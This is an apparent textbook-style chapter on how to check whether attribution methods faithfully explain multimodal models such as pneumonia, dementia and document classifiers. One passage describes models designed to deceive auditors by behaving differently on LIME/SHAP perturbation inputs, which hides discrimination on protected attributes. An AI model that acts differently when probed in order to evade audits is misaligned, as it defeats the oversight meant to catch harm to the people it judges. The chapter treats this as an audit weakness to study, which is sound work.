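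The Shapley values are the same in every column, but the models would behave differently if a hospital's X-ray machine broke down. The model that needs both modalities would lose its whole output of 3, and the model that can use either one would lose nothing. Removing one modality at a time distinguishes the columns, but like occlusion, it gives both modalities zero when the model can use either one.

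*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples of both patterns. A smile that accompanies an obviously funny joke is redundant, since either shows that the speaker is joking. Sarcasm depends on a mismatch between the words and how someone says them, so a listener needs both. These examples describe the information in the data, while the interaction term describes how a particular model uses it, and a model may well ignore the tone of voice.

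Something like the "needs either" pattern turns up in real systems. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza et al., 2026) traces how much the video, the audio and the text each contribute to the score of every word in a generated caption. In one small model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, replacing the audio with silence changed the contributions to words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby". The audio's contribution fell by 0.66 on average and the video's rose by 0.69, while the overall score barely changed. Someone who measured only the score would have concluded that the audio did not matter.

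### The choice of scale

An interaction can appear or disappear depending on the units of the output. Suppose the image doubles a patient's predicted risk and the text doubles it again, so that the output is 1 with neither modality, 2 with either alone and 4 with both. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +1. On a logarithmic scale, each modality adds the same amount with or without the other, so the interaction is zero.

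Probabilities can produce the opposite effect, because they cannot exceed 1. If a model outputs 0.50 with neither modality, 0.88 with either alone and 0.98 with both, the interaction is −0.28. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), those outputs are about 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the effects of the two modalities are additive.

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids the first problem by working with the logarithm of the risk. InterSHAP separates modality effects from interactions and reports the interactions' share of the total. *MSCR* (2026) describes the overall score as ranging from 0 to 1. On the definitions above, with absolute values, the share would be 100 per cent for the model that needs both modalities and 33 per cent (3 out of 9) for the model that needs either. The share alone does not show whether the interaction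 was positive or negative.

Papers also use different formulas, so their percentages are not necessarily comparable. For example, the glioma paper multiplies the interaction by one half, so +3 and −3 in the table would be +1.5 and −1.5 there.

Published interaction shares are often small. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports shares of 5.8 per cent on UR-FUNNY, a collection of clips for detecting humour, and 1.3 per cent on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. A training method designed to increase these shares raised them to 7.3 and 2.5 per cent. Models like these could be close to the "adds them up" column, at least relative to the references used.

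### Generated references

All the terms above depend on what replaces an absent modality. When Cascone and colleagues replaced audio with silence in two versions of the MiniCPM-o model, the scores of the words under study rose on average, so those models evidently process silence as information rather than as a neutral input. A random X-ray from another patient is a more realistic replacement, but it differs from the original in many ways unrelated to the diagnosis.

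Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, generate a reference for each case. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), dates from August 2026 and looks for a similar X-ray and note that the model would classify differently. It works in four steps:

1. Two generative models, one for images and one for text, propose realistic edits to the patient's X-ray and note. The search favours edits that lower the probability of the original prediction.
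2. The program keeps an edited pair only if it changes the predicted class, and only if the change survives when the program adds noise to the edited image and reconstructs it several times.
3. The classifier scores all four combinations of original and edited image with original and edited text.
4. The program computes the three terms in log-odds and averages them over the edited pairs it kept.

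Suppose the log-odds of "pneumonia" are 3.0 for a patient's original X-ray and note, 2.6 with the note edited, −1.0 with the X-ray edited, and −1.2 with both edited. The image term is 2.6 + 1.2 = 3.8, the text term is −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2, and the interaction is 3.0 − 2.6 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.2. The image term is about 90% of the total, and the other two are about 5% each.

The method needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients or weights. It also produces an edited X-ray that the auditor can inspect. In one example, a classifier predicted a collapsed lung although the report ruled it out, and 87 per cent of the attribution went to the image. The edit that changed the prediction removed a tube, the same cue that worried Zech and colleagues.

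### Known reliance as a test

To check the method, Hasić and colleagues built classifiers that they knew relied on a single modality. Each input paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. One classifier learned to report the digit in the picture and another to report the number in the text, so only one modality was useful to each. The researchers then counted, over 100 inputs per classifier, how often each attribution method gave the larger share of the attribution to the correct modality.

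| Method | Image-biased classifier | Text-biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 94% | 12% |
| KernelSHAP | 100% | 40% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% |
| EAGLE | 68% | 94% |
| MultiViz | 57% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 100% | 100% |

Neither column means much without the other, because a method that always picked text would score 0 per cent on the image-biased classifier and 100 per cent on the text-biased one. MM-SHAP comes close to doing this. It gave text an average share of 65 per cent on the text-biased classifier and 55 per cent on the image-biased one. Gradient × input favoured the image, giving it 77 per cent of the credit on a classifier that did not use it.

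The result is evidence against using MM-SHAP on systems of this kind, although Parcalabescu and Frank had tested it only on an older type of model and left generative language models to future work. Hasić and colleagues built their classifiers on Gemma 3, which is a generative language model. The task was also about as easy as such a test can be, since one modality carried all the useful information. InterSHAP and CMA both assigned about 90 per cent of the credit to the right modality, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

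### Flagging unusual predictions

Hasić and colleagues use the three terms to choose predictions for a person to review. They compute the terms for a reference group of cases and measure how far each new case lies from its 25th-nearest neighbour in that group. They flag a new case if very few members of the group are at least as isolated. With 100 reference cases and a threshold of 0.10, the limit is nine.

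They tested this by planting shortcuts in the data. In a set of 2,182 chest X-ray studies with reports, they added a hospital marker to 6 per cent of the images and made it a sign of an abnormal result. In the digit data, a small mark in the corner or a line of text naming a site revealed the answer in 2 per cent of cases. They then kept the test cases in which the classifier followed the planted cue against the other evidence.

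In the X-ray data, the text normally received 72 per cent of the attribution, but the image received 78 per cent when the classifier relied on the hospital marker. At a threshold of 0.10, the program flagged every case with a planted image cue and 74 per cent of those with the text cue, with no false alarms. At 0.20, it flagged 81 per cent of the text cases, but also 4 per cent of clean digit cases and 7 per cent of clean X-rays. InterSHAP separated shortcut cases from clean ones almost as well as CMA, with an AUC of 0.985 on the digits compared with 0.987 for CMA. Both had an AUC of 1.000 on the X-rays.

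CMA's advantage was in locating the cue. The researchers divided the area shared by the edit and the planted marker by the total area the two covered, so a score of 1 is a perfect match. CMA scored 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best competing methods. InterSHAP does not locate anything within a modality.

These groups were small, with 15 cases each for the digits and 10 for the X-rays before the researchers discarded those that did not follow the cue. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70 per cent. The researchers also deliberately kept the cues rare. Each reference group contained only four examples of each shortcut, so a shortcut case could not have 25 close neighbours that relied on the same cue. If a quarter of the reference cases had followed the marker, they would have been neighbours to one another,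 and new cases like them could have looked normal.

That is the situation at the hospitals with the pneumonia model, where every X-ray has a marker. If the model relied on the markers for most patients, its typical profile would reflect that reliance, and a review of atypical profiles would miss it. The flagging also depended on a shift from text to image. A model that usually relies on the lungs and occasionally on the marker might have the same image share in both cases.

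Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss common shortcuts, that unusual cases may be legitimate, and that an edit can change the prediction without making clinical sense. The search slightly favours text because it uses the classifier's scores both to propose and to select text edits, but only to select image edits. Generating the references takes 45 to 71 seconds per case, which is tolerable for an audit but slow for a clinic.

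They also ran CMA on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, with 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The text's share rose from 30 per cent for the shortest case descriptions to 53 per cent for the longest, while the image's fell from 42 to 16 per cent. This fits what Buckley and colleagues had found about accuracy and informative text. Interactions made up 28 to 38 per cent of the total, far more than in the controlled classifiers. Nobody knows the true shares for these cases, so the test shows that CMA can run on a commercial model but not that its percentages are right.

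### Credit for tests that a patient never had

Hospital records are often incomplete, and a model still needs a placeholder for each missing test result. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, published in October 2026, measures how much attribution these placeholders receive. It defines this "phantom attribution" as the absent modalities' share of the total absolute attribution.

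The study included 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and complete records. Its model used six modalities to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Two of the modalities, cognitive tests and demographic details, were always available. The study hid every combination of the other four (MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid and genotype) and computed Shapley values with modalities as players.

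It compared five ways of handling the gaps. On average, between 12 and 23 per cent of the credit went to modalities that the model had not received. With all four hidden, the figure was between 28 and 45 per cent. Filling in the average value and flagging the result as missing gave the lowest average. Even leaving the modality out of the model's input gave 13 per cent, since its absence can also change the output. The five approaches predicted dementia about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference.

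Filling in the average without a flag gave a phantom share of 18 per cent when the baseline was drawn from real participants. The first calculation had given exactly zero because its baseline was also the average patient, so the stand-in could not receive any credit.

The study treats any credit given to an absent modality as unfaithful. That is too strict if the goal is to explain what moved the output, because the value substituted for the missing modality can move it, and a score that reflects this is faithful to the model. The mistake is in reading the score as evidence from a scan that was never done.

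The study's results give reason to expect that mistake. When three open language models turned the attributions into reports for doctors, they mentioned a missing test in only 48 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 88 per cent when the prompt named the missing tests. Some reports said that a scan was unlikely to change the assessment because its contribution was small, although that contribution came from the stand-in. Restoring the real PET result changed the predicted probability by at least ten percentage points in 26 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on how the model handled the missing result.

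### Negative scores for audio

A modality's score can also be negative. When the score measures accuracy, a negative value suggests that the model would do better without that modality. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (March 2026), Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez report negative Shapley values for audio in seven of the ten models they tested.

Their benchmark starts with video, audio and text that all depict the same subject, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar. People identified the subject from any one of the three between 93 and 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three modalities with material about something else and asked a question about the original subject, with declining to answer as one of the five options. Declining was nearly always the correct response when all three had changed, and almost never when any was still intact.

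Replacing only the text with incorrect text lowered average accuracy on the synthetic half of the benchmark from 90.0 to 70.5 per cent. Replacing only the video lowered it to 83.9 per cent, and replacing only the audio lowered it to 89.3 per cent. These models relied heavily on text and hardly at all on audio. They include Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The text descriptions may also have been richer than the sounds.

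The negative values are less convincing. The largest was −24 percentage points, for audio in Gemini 2.0, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison in which both other modalities are wrong. Gemini 2.0 scored 81.8 per cent with all three modalities wrong and 10.2 per cent with only the audio right. That difference of −71.6 points has a weight of one third, so it contributes −23.9 points. In each of the other three comparisons, the scores differ by less than four points, and these differences almost cancel.

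But the correct answer changes between those two conditions, from declining to naming a fact. A model that ignores audio completely and declines whenever the video and the text disagree would be right about 98 per cent of the time with everything wrong and about 3 per cent of the time with only the audio right, so this comparison alone would give audio about −32 points. A model that ignores audio would therefore produce the same negative score that leads Al Nazi and colleagues to conclude that audio actively harms most of these models.

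### An equal split is not the goal

Very different multimodal models can have the same 50–50 split, as the three in the two-player table do, so an even split alone doesn't show that a model is sound. A model that relies on the hospital marker in the image and the word "cough" in the note could also have one.

Parcalabescu and Frank expect an even split between image and text, on average, when a model judges whether a caption fits an image, because the model must compare the two and neither is useful alone. They do not assume this split for other tasks, and Hasić and colleagues likewise do not treat balance as desirable in itself.

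In other tasks the right split varies from case to case. Gat and colleagues examined a model that counts the people in a scene from a picture and a sound recording. Audio had a normalised perceptual score of 9 per cent with good pictures and 24 per cent with poor ones. The model should rely more on audio when the pictures are poor, so training it towards a fixed share would have made it worse with either good pictures or poor ones.

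The same caution applies to interaction shares. The method that raised the share on UR-FUNNY from 5.8 to 7.3 per cent made that model's output depend slightly more on combinations of modalities, but the increase does not show whether those combinations were sensible. *MSCR* has better evidence for a similar claim. It reports higher interaction shares and also that its models more often gave the right answer on examples where predictors using only the audio or only the video had failed.

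For the pneumonia model, the hospitals would have to work out how they expect credit to be split between the X-ray and the note for particular kinds of patient. If the note contains only "routine check before surgery", nearly all the credit should go to the X-ray. If the X-ray is badly blurred and the note describes a week of fever, a large share for the text would be reasonable. A large share for the image in that case would be a reason to look at the corner with the marker.

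## Checking an attribution when the true driver is unknown

A company that sorts scanned documents by type might ask whether its classifier relies on the words or on the look of the page. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) investigated this for LayoutLMv3, a model that receives a document's words, their order and positions on the page, and an image of the page. One of the model's tasks was to sort documents from RVL-CDIP, which has 16 categories, including letters, budgets and scientific publications.

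The researchers computed attributions for test documents, took the top-scoring 10 per cent of features in each, and counted how many belonged to each modality. With raw attention, which takes its scores directly from the model's attention layers, the image supplied up to 80 per cent of the top features. With occlusion, the image also had the largest share, but text and layout had moderate shares. With integrated gradients, text had the largest share.

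No one knows whether LayoutLMv3 relied on the words or the appearance of the page, and accuracy does not settle the question. LayoutLMv3 classified 94.1 per cent of the documents correctly, while BERT, which receives only the text, classified 89.7 per cent correctly. The words are therefore enough to classify most documents, but LayoutLMv3 may still have relied on the appearance of the page.

Raw attention may differ from occlusion and integrated gradients partly because it gives each word a single score, while the other two score the word's text, order and layout separately. That cannot explain why occlusion and integrated gradients disagree with each other, because both were applied to the same output and features, with the same baselines. Occlusion removed words in windows of eight, so it would have underestimated the text's importance if the remaining words carried the same information.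 But it also removed the image in small patches, so it could have underestimated the image's importance for the same reason.

### Seventeen metrics and no answer key

Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on four models and eight datasets to find out which to trust, using 17 metrics. Nine of the metrics concern faithfulness. The others concern the simplicity of the maps, their stability when the input changes slightly, and properties such as completeness.

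Occlusion did best overall, and the researchers recommend it as a reasonable choice. However, the four most faithful methods included occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients, so highly ranked methods could still lead to opposite conclusions about RVL-CDIP. The researchers also criticized integrated gradients because its maps spread importance over the whole document and were hard to interpret. But a model may well use words from all over a document, so these maps may be faithful even though they are inconvenient.

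The study found two of the faithfulness metrics unreliable. Monotonicity gives a map 1 if the output changes in the expected direction at every step as the program alters the features in order of their scores, and 0 otherwise. Nearly every map got 0, because a single small change in the wrong direction is enough. Infidelity, in a version that adds random noise to the input, gave almost the same value to every method except the two based on attention, whose values were close to each other. Neither metric correlated with the other measures of faithfulness.

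Many of the differences on the remaining metrics were not statistically significant. The case for occlusion also depends on what those metrics measure.

### Maps that look right

The quickest checks are to look at the map or to measure how well it matches regions that people have marked, and both assess plausibility. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods. A third of those papers offered only anecdotal evidence that their method worked.

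The documents in RVL-CDIP come from the tobacco industry. When Saifullah and colleagues listed the words that most often received high attribution scores in each category, "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" appeared in several unrelated ones. Someone grading these attribution maps would probably mark them down, because the word "Cigarette" does not make a document a letter. But if the model had learned such an association from the archive, the maps would be correct and the model would be at fault. A grader cannot tell from the maps alone whether the fault is in the attribution method or the model.

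The opposite mistake is to accept a map because it highlights the right object. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) included two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, in a comparison on photographs. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The highest-scoring pixel fell on the animal or object in 78 per cent of cases for deconvolution and 84 per cent for guided backpropagation.

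But the maps hardly changed when the researchers asked for an explanation of a different category. On a scale where 1 means two maps are identical, the similarity was 0.9999 for deconvolution and 0.98 for guided backpropagation. The attribution scores also had almost no correlation with how far the output fell when the researchers replaced random groups of pixels. These methods mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture, and photographers tend to center the main object.

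### Scrambling the model

An attribution that describes a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests:

- **Random weights:** They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage.
- **Random labels:** They shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to categories, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

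Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because it produced almost the same maps when every weight was random. These maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network computes. The researchers warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

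The hospital marker could cause this mistake because its bright letters have sharp edges against the dark background. An edge-tracing method might highlight the marker on every X-ray, even if the network doesn't use it, and the auditor would then look for a shortcut the model never learned.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, traced a weakness of the test to the choice of images. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps could then be correct for both.

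Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network had to differ from the correct map for a random one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group, which included the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random network.

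So a failure counts against a method only on a task where the two networks should have different maps. The photographs in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison mostly show one main object, so their maps for different categories may be similar partly for the same reason, which is not a flaw in the method.

Passing the test shows even less. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and paint the resulting noise over the X-ray. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, so it would pass, but the maps would contain no information about what the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test may be too weak to separate the many methods now in use. It is still worth running because it takes little compute, and a method that fails on a well-chosen task is no use for examining a model.

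### Removing the top features

Deletion and insertion are among the most popular measures of faithfulness for images. Deletion replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a baseline, records the model's output, and repeats with the next highest until none of the original image is left. If the attribution has found the pixels the model depends on, the output falls quickly, and the area under the curve of output against pixels replaced is small. Insertion starts from an all-baseline image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is better.

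The result of a deletion test depends on how the test deletes features. For example, if a linear model outputs 3a + b and a patient has a = 1 and b = 5, the output is 8. If deleting a feature means setting it to 0, deleting b lowers the output by 5 and deleting a lowers it by 3, so an attribution that ranks b first does better. If deleting means adding random noise, noise in a changes the output three times as much as the same amount of noise in b, so an attribution that ranks a first does better.

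Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. With a baseline of zero, the methods with the best deletion score include occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. With added noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. The researchers also ranked more than 15 methods on a standard image network, using 11 baselines and over 2,000 photographs, and the order changed considerably with the baseline. A developer could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing the baseline.

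Removing pixels also creates off-distribution inputs. A chest X-ray with a grey square in the corner is unlike anything in the pneumonia model's training data. If the model's score falls when the square covers the marker, the cause could be either the loss of the marker or the addition of the square. Picard and colleagues found that networks assigned categories with high confidence to images containing only the baseline, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's prediction.

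Insertion suffers more from this problem than deletion because it starts with an image that is all baseline. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still close to normal. Rankings by insertion were more stable across baselines. Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to the strange starting image, which favours any method that quickly makes the picture look normal.

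*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) instead treats insertion as the main measure, on the grounds that networks can react misleadingly to small deletions. If both objections are sound, neither curve is safe to use alone.

### Better replacements and their limits

One remedy is to measure how much the output changes when pixels are removed regardless of their importance. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also removes randomly chosen pixels and uses the result as a lower bound. If removing the top pixels affects the output no more than removing random ones, the attribution has done no better than chance at finding pixels that matter to the model. The control is imperfect because random pixels are scattered across the image while the top ones often form a block, and a network may react differently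 to the two patterns of removal.

To choose their baselines, Saifullah and colleagues replaced random features with candidates such as a mask token for words or an average image for the page, and kept those that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every candidate removes information, so a larger drop probably reflects how strange the altered input is.

Replacing part of an image can also have little effect because the replacement contains the same information. If all the X-rays in a collection came from one hospital, the average X-ray would still have that hospital's marker in the corner. Pasting the average corner over the original would barely change a model's output, even if the model relied entirely on the marker.

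Filling the deleted region with a realistic picture from a generative model can also give a faithful attribution a poor score. Picard and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first. When the program deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the photograph, so the classifier's output stays high and the attribution scores poorly.

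None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested removed the information without making the image abnormal. They instead made a baseline image for each network, using an optimisation program to adjust the image until the last layer before the output receives only zeros. This baseline gave a better compromise than the others. However, an auditor needs access to the network's internals to make it, and the program may not find the best solution.

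### Occlusion graded by its own method

A deletion test first sets the top-ranked feature to the baseline and records how far the output falls. Occlusion scores every feature this way and ranks the one with the largest fall first, so no method can beat it at that step if the test and occlusion use the same baseline. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) likewise argues that value zeroing, which sets features to zero, should in theory achieve the best possible deletion and insertion results for language models when the test measures changes in probability.

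The guarantee strictly covers only the first step, because later steps remove several features together and occlusion can underrate features that duplicate each other. But the advantage is still built into the test.

Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to a wide family of metrics that compare an attribution's predictions with the model's outputs on artificial inputs near the original. For any such metric, one could define an attribution method that finds the scores with the smallest error, and that method would win by definition. With random Gaussian noise and squared error, the winning method is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks towards zero. With features switched on and off under suitable weights, the winning method is SHAP. An auditor's choice among these metrics therefore largely determines which method wins.

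*DocXEval* gave occlusion this advantage by using the same feature groups and baselines in its metrics as in the attribution methods. This does not fully explain the ranking, because raw attention also did well on faithfulness without replacing any features. Raw attention's result is somewhat better evidence than occlusion's that the image matters for RVL-CDIP, though it is still only a rank among 13 methods.

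The results of Kavak and Wachinger may reflect a similar overlap. Their best method, a version of integrated gradients that averages over 16 baselines of random noise, came first on seven of nine metrics. Its average deletion score was 0.09, compared with 0.26 for the usual black baseline (lower is better). The random noise averages to mid-grey, and the deletion test replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably close to mid-grey. That similarity could explain some of the lead, although the method also did best on a test that removes no pixels and instead checks whether the maps change when the category changes.

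### Retraining without the top features

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a way round off-distribution inputs called ROAR, short for remove and retrain. If the altered images are strange because the network has never seen any, one can train a new network on them. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, applied ROAR to tables of personal data as follows:

1. Compute attributions for the training examples and average them to rank the columns.
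2. Replace the top columns with their average values in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the columns.

A faster fall in accuracy gives the attribution a better score. Any fall must come from lost information, because the new model was trained on inputs with the blanks.

However, the new model can rely on different features from Model A. If ROAR removed the copy of the label that Model A used, the new model would predict just as accurately from the other copy, and ROAR would score a correct attribution as worthless.

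ROAR, which removes the top-ranked input and retrains the model, can even give a wrong attribution the better score. Suppose a pneumonia model uses only the note, which supports an accuracy of 80 per cent, and ignores the X-ray, which would support 90 per cent. A correct attribution ranks the note first. When ROAR removes the note, the new model learns to use the X-ray, and accuracy rises to 90 per cent. An incorrect attribution ranks the X-ray first, and after its removal the new model reaches only 80 per cent. ROAR favours the attribution that leads to lower accuracy after retraining, so the incorrect one scores better. The test has measured which modality is more informative in the data, not which one the original model used.

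ROAR also barely distinguished between methods in Katakam's experiments. On data about income and credit card defaults, the areas under the accuracy curves for five methods were all about 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01. The same five methods differed widely on artificial data with known answers. Katakam's own method did best there on most measures but came last in the ROAR test on the income data.

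Katakam points out that ROAR evaluates one ranking for the whole dataset, not the explanation of any single case. Overlapping columns could also explain the small differences, since a retrained model can often use one column in place of another. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, since testing five methods at five removal levels with four random seeds requires retraining 100 models for each dataset.

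### When methods and metrics agree

Katakam calls it circular to check attribution methods by whether they agree, because this rewards methods for resembling one another. Agreement would be strong evidence if the methods had independent faults, but many of them run the model on artificial inputs, so a single fault can affect all of those methods.

Rawal and colleagues demonstrated this with models that other researchers had designed to deceive auditors. On real records, these models base their decisions on a protected attribute such as sex or race. They switch to a harmless feature when they detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. LIME or SHAP then attributes the decisions to the harmless feature, and auditors miss the discrimination.

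Rawal and colleagues tested whether faithfulness metrics would detect the deception. Using data on credit and criminal justice, they wrote true explanations that named the protected attribute and false ones that named the harmless feature. They scored both kinds with two common metrics, PGI and PGU. PGI measures how much adding noise to the features ranked as important changes the output, and PGU does the same for those ranked as unimportant.

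PGI failed to rank the true explanations above the false ones in 3 of 10 tests and PGU failed in 7 of 10, for a combined error rate of 50 per cent. The models' designers meant to deceive only LIME or SHAP, but the metrics also rely on artificial inputs. An auditor who used such a metric to confirm a SHAP explanation could therefore have been misled by both the explanation and the metric.

Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative, AXE, that uses only real records. For each patient, it takes the features that the attribution ranks highest and finds the other patients most similar in those features. It then checks whether the model's outputs for those patients predict its output for the original patient. The AXE score is the share of patients for whom the prediction is correct.

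Suppose a model's output depends only on whether a patient's temperature is above a cut-off. Patients with similar temperatures nearly all get the same output, so an attribution to temperature gets a score close to 100 per cent. If the attribution is to height instead, and height is unrelated to temperature, patients of similar height will have mixed outputs. With half of all patients above the cut-off, the score will be about 50 per cent.

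AXE ranked the true explanations first in all ten tests. The true ones scored 0.955 to 1.000 and the false ones 0.680 to 0.765. These tests suited AXE well because a single feature determined the models' decisions on real records and was therefore also the best predictor of them.

AXE would do worse with overlapping features because it measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. For Model A, an attribution to the unused copy of the label would get a perfect AXE score.

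### Different metrics, different claims

Metrics can also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. They advise researchers to report several metrics and any disagreements among them.

*DocXEval* found strong correlations among five of its faithfulness metrics. All five replace features with the same baselines, so their agreement does not amount to five independent confirmations. The one faithfulness metric that adds noise instead did not correlate with them, but it hardly distinguished between most of the methods.

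In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) analysed eight metrics and found that these test different claims about the model. They argue that much of the disagreement is therefore not measurement error. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when a program removes the highlighted features, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when the program removes everything else. Other metrics test whether the sizes of the scores match the sizes of the changes in the output.

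Suppose the pneumonia model responds to a cloudy patch in a patient's X-ray and to the words "fever" and "cough" in the note.

| Features the model receives | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 |
| Patch only | 0.50 |
| "Cough" only | 0.20 |
| "Fever" and "cough" | 0.80 |
| Patch and "fever" | 0.60 |

One explanation names the patch and another names "cough". Keeping only the patch lowers the output by 0.40, and keeping only "cough" lowers it by 0.70, so the patch is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing the patch lowers the output by 0.10, and removing "cough" lowers it by 0.30, so "cough" is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. The patch alone preserves more of the output, but the output depends more on "cough" when the other two features are present.

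More data or more careful computation would not remove this kind of disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the metric based on how people will use the explanation, and they use loans as an example. A US lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose these reasons. Their method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile.

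An approved profile is a sensible baseline because the notice is supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. The rules require the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, but they do not prescribe a single way of selecting them.

Any metric an auditor chooses will mostly rank methods against each other. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that metrics usually cannot show how good an attribution is in absolute terms, because there is no true attribution to compare it with. In Kavak and Wachinger's study, the winning method also led on faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed scores of random groups of pixels with how much replacing those pixels lowers the model's output. Its average correlation was only 0.21 out of a possible 1, and a hospital that knew only its rank might have expected a much higher value.

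### Rejecting and confirming an attribution

Some of these checks can reject an attribution, and they catch different errors. If an attribution for Model A identifies the unused copy of the label as important, AXE cannot detect the mistake, but replacing that copy reveals it because the output does not change. For the models designed to deceive auditors, replacing features can give misleading results, while AXE detects the false explanation. A randomisation test can rule out a whole method, but only if the trained and random networks should have different maps for the task.

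A model may still use a feature even when an attribution naming it fails one of these checks. If the model can use either the X-ray or the note, removing one may change nothing even though the model was using it. The blood test model from earlier needs a patient's sex to interpret the reading, but sex alone does not predict its output, so AXE would give a low score to an attribution that named only sex. In both cases, the failed check rejects a narrower claim than "the model uses this feature". A poor match with human judgement, a poor ROAR result or disagreement with other methods is not enough to reject an attribution for a particular model.

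None of the checks can confirm that an attribution is faithful. A good deletion result shows only that replacing specific features in a specific way changed the output. It does not show that the attribution divides credit correctly among the features, or that the model would respond the same way to a more natural change.

If the company's own figures showed that replacing parts of the page image affected LayoutLMv3's output more than replacing windows of words did, it could report that result, but not yet that the classifier relies mostly on the image. To support that claim, it would need to test the attribution methods on a similar model whose reliance it already knew, or change the documents in realistic ways and see whether the classifications changed.

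## Testing attribution methods on models with planted shortcuts

An auditor who needs a model with known reliance can build one. A planted shortcut is a cue that researchers put into the training data on purpose, so that they can verify the model's reliance on it and then see whether an attribution method detects that reliance. For the pneumonia model, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Stamp a small symbol onto the training X-rays of patients with pneumonia, and leave the other X-rays alone.
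2. Train a model on the altered data.
3. Add the symbol to X-rays that the model scores as healthy, and check that their scores rise.
4. Compute attributions and see whether they point to the symbol. Repeat this for a model trained without the symbol, whose attributions should not point to it.

Hasić and colleagues used this approach to test attribution to whole modalities. Most of the studies below use it for cues within an image.

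### Why planting a cue is not enough

A model can ignore a planted cue if it can get the answers right another way. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell dogs from birds in pictures whose background always matched the label, and treated the background as the only correct attribution. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both. A heatmap that highlighted the dog could therefore have been faithful, but it would have failed the test.

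Researchers can get around this problem by adding the cue to new images after training and measuring how the model responds, or by changing the labels so that only the cue predicts them.

### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the models after training. Their study was the first to focus on shortcuts the auditor does not know about. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis. The model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, and the engineer has no reason to suspect the tag.

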